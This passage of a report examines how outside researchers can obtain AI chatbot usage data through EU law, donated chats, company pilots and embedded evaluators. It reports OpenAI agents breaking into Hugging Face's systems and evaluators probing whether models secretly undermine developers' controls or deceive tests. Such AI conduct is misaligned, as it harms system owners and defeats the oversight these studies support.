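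Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they treated the application like a research grant request when it was closer to a legal filing that a company could attack in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. This advice is sensible, but easier for large universities to follow. Pierri and colleagues add that the work of getting data requires funding, which researchers often need data to win.

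The lack of approvals does not prove that coordinators are too strict. The Irish regulator published its guidance only in February 2026, after the first applications were in, and has to handle requests about most of the large platforms. Early applicants were also still learning the rules. Weller said coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. But no coordinator has yet ordered a platform to hand over data, so nobody can know how often platforms will ask for changes or how good the data will be.

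Applicants also have little guidance on what to request. Weller called the platforms' data catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers wanted the results of platforms' A/B tests, but they can't request a test by name if they don't know it took place.

### What applies to chatbots

Article 40's route to public data would be of little help in studying most chatbots, because hardly any of their conversations are public. Grok's replies on X were an exception, so outsiders could count its sexualised images. The X ruling on scraping may help researchers study chatbots that post on social networks, but to study private conversations they would have to become vetted researchers or find volunteers willing to share theirs.

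Chatbot conversations may be better suited to collection by volunteers than social media feeds were. A Facebook feed is full of other people's posts, so Facebook could object that a volunteer had no right to share them. A chatbot conversation usually involves only one person, who can agree to donate it. Researchers would still have to remove details about friends and relatives the user mentions. The chatbot company could also try to stop the collection, as Facebook did.

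An error like the one in Social Science One's dataset would be harder to catch in chat logs. Giglietto could compare the dataset with a second source from Facebook, and researchers who doubted a CrowdTangle figure could look up the post, but they can't look up a stranger's conversation with a chatbot. Published totals and test accounts therefore matter more for chatbots than for social media.

Some restrictions that are excessive for public posts are reasonable for private chats. Democracy Reporting International cites a 2022 report in which the European Digital Media Observatory recommended clean rooms only for high-risk data. Conversations about suicide or a failing marriage clearly qualify. But the Observatory also said researchers in a clean room should be able to bring in other data, export results and let others repeat the analysis. A short review before publication can also be justified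 if the company may remove only personal details and must disclose any removals.

Chatbot trials can run into the same problem as the election studies. If a company made its chatbot less flattering halfway through a trial of daily limits, the comparison group would get the changed chatbot too. Researchers should therefore publish a dated list of product changes with their results, so that readers can judge whether the comparison group was using the normal product.

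Having a regulator choose the researchers avoids the company's conflict of interest, but either can be slow, as X's record and the 49 pending applications show. Delay is a bigger problem for chatbots, because public posts often stay online for years, while a company may delete chats long before a coordinator finishes an 80-working-day assessment.

In December 2024, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data related to the Romanian elections while it looked into them. A similar order to a chatbot company could be limited to weekly usage totals, and would then be much narrower than the order that forced OpenAI to keep deleted conversations.

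Companies could probably invoke the security exception most convincingly when researchers ask about slow misuse campaigns, because a full record of how a provider linked 30 accounts would help the next attacker avoid being linked. The company would still have to propose an alternative, such as letting the researchers examine closed cases on its premises. Companies would find it much harder to argue that sharing a count of late-night users endangers security.

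## What access outsiders have to AI usage data today

Outsiders can study some chatbot conversations without a company's permission or a regulator's order, by downloading public collections or asking users to donate their chats. Companies control nearly all other usage data and have so far shared it only in small pilots.

### Public and donated chats

WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI used to test its forecasts, began with about a million conversations. Each record includes the time, the user's country and a hashed IP address. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million conversations, from websites where people try out different models.

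Unrepresentative use is a bigger weakness of these collections than their size. If WildChat's users behaved like Claude's, a million conversations would include about 770 with severe potential to distort beliefs. But Anthropic says that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than its own traffic. WildChat's users also knew that strangers would be able to read their conversations, so people with something private to discuss had good reason to use another service.

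Public collections are even less suited to tracking people over time. WildChat's users did not need accounts, and network addresses don't reliably identify individuals. Fifty people sharing an office's address can look like one heavy user, while someone who switches from home internet to a mobile network can look like two people.

Donated histories solve this problem because they keep each person's conversations together and in order. The Rutgers collection, from 73,852 Americans, is large enough to include some people in trouble. If its donors were typical of ChatGPT's users, about 110 of them would show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. The 52 people whose histories Cheng and colleagues studied would probably include none.

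People who donate their chat logs are unlikely to be typical users. Those who are ashamed of how they use a chatbot may refuse to take part, or delete some conversations first. A sample can also overrepresent harm, as in the study of delusional spirals, which recruited people because a chatbot had harmed them. A company could help researchers correct for these biases by publishing a few figures about all its users, such as how many hours a week they spend on the service. Researchers could then check whether their donors used it more or less than most.

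A chat history donated by a user also rarely shows which experiment group the user was in or how the safety filters classified the messages, and only the company has those records.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026, three outside groups designed studies that Anthropic ran on its own records. The groups were a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and the nonprofit evaluator METR. Anthropic believes these were the first independent, public studies of an AI company's usage data by outsiders.

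| Group | Sample | Subject | Share of result groups removed or edited | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | How much time programmers save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

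The partnerships began in February. Each group proposed questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for Insights. After a trial run on WildChat, each group could revise its questions once more before Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed them. Anthropic then ran the studies on its own servers, at its own expense, using conversations from April and May. Its staff read every label before releasing the results.

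The researchers received only labels and counts. They had about 60 days to analyse them and send Anthropic a first draft. In August, Anthropic published the same results the researchers had received, so anyone can check a group's conclusions against its data, but they can't check whether the data accurately describes the conversations.

The contracts limited Anthropic's review to four subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The accuracy review is the easiest to abuse, since a company could call any unwelcome finding inaccurate. Anthropic says it asked only for corrections to how the drafts described Insights.

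Anthropic removed or edited results that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It shared most of the other results about misuse, such as groups of people asking for help with a forbidden activity. Anthropic also removed the answers to one question from Oxford's results because the question was poorly worded, and the percentages in the table exclude that question.

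If the Stanford figure applies to the whole sample, about 10,700 conversations were in groups that Anthropic removed or edited. Anthropic has a good reason to leave methods that evade its safeguards out of a public dataset, but an auditor checking those safeguards would want to see those methods. Anthropic could let such an auditor read the missing labels on its premises.

### What the three groups found

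The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Claude users were most likely to bring these tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money.

In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. They often ran into friction, but working out why Claude had misunderstood them could improve the result. People also differed in how well they understood Claude's output and how much they learned from it. This matters for studying reliance on AI because a person can direct a task competently while losing the ability to do it alone.

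In Oxford's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The warmth may have improved their mood, or cheerful people may have drawn warmer replies. The results also rely on Claude's judgement of users' emotions, and the published accuracy tests of Insights did not cover that judgement. The Oxford group found similar patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment in a separate study of ordinary internet browsing.

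METR asked Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks took with different Claude models. The early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR checked Claude's estimates on tasks from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated with the known times.

None of the groups set out to measure any of the four harms. But METR's sampling dates would suit a study of manipulation because they covered the weeks before and after a new model's release. The same design could show whether conversations became more flattering after a release, if the researchers accounted for changes in what people asked.

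### The Imperial College privacy test

Before the results came out, Anthropic asked a security and privacy laboratory at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The testers had two weeks and were given the labels, a description of the privacy risks Anthropic wanted to guard against, and $1,000 of Claude credit, with an offer of more. They could use anything the public could obtain, including social media, public records and other chat datasets.

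The testers did not identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's label repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the testers could not connect the project's use to any person or organisation. It plans to change how Claude writes the labels and to run the same test on future releases.

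This is good evidence that the published labels are safe from ordinary snooping. The testers worked from finished results, so unlike the attackers of the copy of Clio, they could not plant conversations in advance. They also found the project even though Anthropic's staff had already read every label, which shows that human reviewers can overlook revealing phrases.

### What the pilot left out

All the conversations came from individuals on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans. The pilot excluded Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who used Claude through its API, so it had no data on, for example, companion apps that other businesses build on Claude. The Claude Code sample was limited further to people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

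The Oxford researchers also could not follow users over time. They could report that warmth and good moods occurred together, but not whether people who enjoyed Claude's company later saw less of their friends.

Anthropic has not decided how far to expand the programme and is collecting requests from other researchers. It found the pilot slow and demanding by an AI company's standards. It chose the first three groups partly because it already knew them and trusted them to put up with early problems. That was sensible for a trial, but a larger programme would be more independent if someone outside Anthropic selected the researchers.

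### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR also has a team at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

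According to Sizov, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove material in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. METR may publicly criticise a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

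The mention of customer data suggests METR's staff might come across some. But neither Anthropic's announcement nor Sizov's report describes METR reading customers' conversations. The purpose of the work is to assess the risks of Anthropic's models and practices. METR has worked with Anthropic in both ways, but its known research on Claude's users relied on labels and counts.

METR's first report since the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered a different topic: how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week stay, from 12 August to 29 October, in which METR did the work of about two and a half full-time staff. METR conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing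 power, headcount and AI use.

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the one it had described in October.

If METR audited logs under the same terms, it might be able to report that dependency had doubled while Anthropic removed the figures that would let anyone check. METR did publish a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least judge how much they are taking on trust.

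### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the four groups taking part, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

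| Assessor | What it will study | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
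| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use", which leaves out the public's use of ChatGPT. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and will examine whether models have tried to undermine controls during internal use. This comes closest to studying deployment, but the records are of OpenAI's use of its own models.

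Transluce's work could show that OpenAI's tests miss manipulative replies, but it would not show how often users receive them.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This provision would be useful in an audit of logs, because outsiders would learn how OpenAI responded to any request for customers' conversations. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The six-week period begins in early December, and the two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

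### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI let three outside investigators read some of its records. Two were from METR and one was from the research group Redwood Research, and they spent six days on site. They state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of their work. They took no payment, and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had noted.

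OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covered events before and after those dates. Their work also excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's systems, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not vouch for its account.

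Within those limits, they had better access to raw records than any of Anthropic's outside research partners. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them run large amounts of automated analysis. The transcripts came from agents taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI did not have to protect the privacy of chatbot users.

A week of records was enough to study how hundreds of agents worked together, because the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files that week. To investigate a slow harm such as dependency, investigators would need records from a longer period, and the right to extend that period if the evidence pointed to earlier events.

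The published terms of these arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI do not include a study of customers' conversations.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

European law may soon let some outsiders obtain usage data without relying on a company's goodwill. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so OpenAI's duties begin at the end of December. They include giving data to vetted researchers, assessing the service's systemic risks, and paying for an independent audit every year.

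The dispute is about which conversations researchers can request. Under the narrow view, the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, which the act defines as a service for searching, in principle, all websites. Researchers could then request data only on conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. They could not request data on a personal conversation, such as one about a sister's Sunday lunch, that ChatGPT can answer without searching.

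On the broad view, search is too closely tied to the rest of ChatGPT to separate. People type into the same box whether or not they want a search, and ChatGPT can run one without being asked. The act also requires companies to assess risks from the "design or functioning of their service and its related systems", and those risks include serious harm to mental well-being.

The difference is large for a study of dependency. If someone talks to ChatGPT 90 nights in a row and it searches the web on six of them, the records under the narrow view would show only six nights of use, so a heavy user would look like an occasional one.

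The broad view is more convincing for conversations that include a search. A user might search for the symptoms of an illness, then spend three hours in the same conversation becoming more frightened without searching again. Researchers who received only the search would miss the harm. The broad view is less convincing for conversations without a search, because OpenAI could object that one feature had brought the whole chatbot under rules for search engines.

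The designation alone does not settle whether researchers can get ChatGPT conversations that don't include searches, and nobody can enforce a request for ChatGPT's data before OpenAI's duties begin. The first test may come when a researcher asks for those conversations and OpenAI asks for changes to the request. The Irish regulator would decide, because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, and either side might then go to court.

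Even a complete victory for the broad view would not give researchers everyone's conversations, because the vetting rules and privacy law would still apply.

### What other laws make companies disclose

Most new AI laws require companies to report accidents or describe their safety plans. They require very little disclosure about ordinary use, and almost none of it goes to independent researchers.

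| Law | Information related to use | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, and other information on request | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | What a company learned from monitoring a model after release | The AI Office, with some summaries for the public |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency services office, which will publish anonymised summaries |
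| California's SB 243 | How many times a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | State officials |
| New York's companion chatbot law | No regular reports on use | Nobody |

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a general-purpose model through an API, ask for its source code and appoint independent experts to help. It could also request usage data if it needed them to check whether a company was obeying the law. Outside researchers have no right of their own to request such data.

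Companies sign the code of practice voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must also monitor their models after release, and the code suggests analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. For this monitoring, they should give outside evaluators free access to the models and their reasoning, but this access does not include the logs.

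Signatories must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15 days. These reports could alert the Commission to a new kind of harm but are much less useful for measuring it, because the company first has to connect the harm to its model. Someone who slowly loses touch with friends may never tell anyone that a chatbot was involved.

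SB 53 sets a higher threshold. It mainly concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A slight increase in loneliness for each of a million people would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar purpose but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's usual 15 days.

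SB 243 is the only one of these laws that requires regular public figures on how often something happens in chatbot conversations. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number is easy to misread. Suppose two services each have 1,000 conversations in which someone expresses suicidal thoughts, and one refers the user to a crisis line in 900 of them and the other in 100. The safer service will report nine times as many referrals, which could make it look more dangerous. The figures would mean much more if companies also had to report how many such conversations they detected.

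New York's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. Outsiders can check for both with test accounts, which is easier than finding out how many real users needed help.

The US government can demand some information from AI companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The agency can publish what it learns, but outside researchers cannot use its powers to ask companies their own questions.

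Two bills introduced in the Senate that autumn would not, in their original form, give independent researchers access to usage records. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and let it demand their code, training data and weights. The GUARD Act would keep companion chatbots away from minors. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass them.

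### Which harms each route can reach

The table shows what an outsider could learn through each route as of early December 2026. The entry for vetted researchers describes what they could learn if the Irish regulator took the broad view of ChatGPT's designation.

| Route | Manipulation | Dependency | Aggregate misuse | Slow misuse campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Examples, and rough rates for old models | Very little, because they do not follow people reliably | Rough shares of each kind of request, from an untypical group | Very little |
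| Donated chats | Full conversations, and surveys of the people in them | The best source so far, but only for volunteers | Estimates for volunteers | Almost nothing, because attackers do not volunteer |
| Anthropic's pilot | Rates, if researchers check the questions carefully | Single conversations only | Good for common uses by individual customers | Only large campaigns, and no methods of evading safeguards |
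| Evaluators inside companies | Whether a company's tests would catch it | Nothing under the published plans | Nothing under the published plans | How monitoring performs on agents in tests and internal use |
| Vetted researchers studying ChatGPT | Possible from 2027 | Possible from 2027, if codes link each user's records | Possible from 2027 | Possible, but OpenAI could raise security objections |
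| Incident reports and other AI laws | Serious cases that companies recognise | Counts of crisis referrals in California from 2027 | Very little | Some serious attacks, mostly reported to officials |
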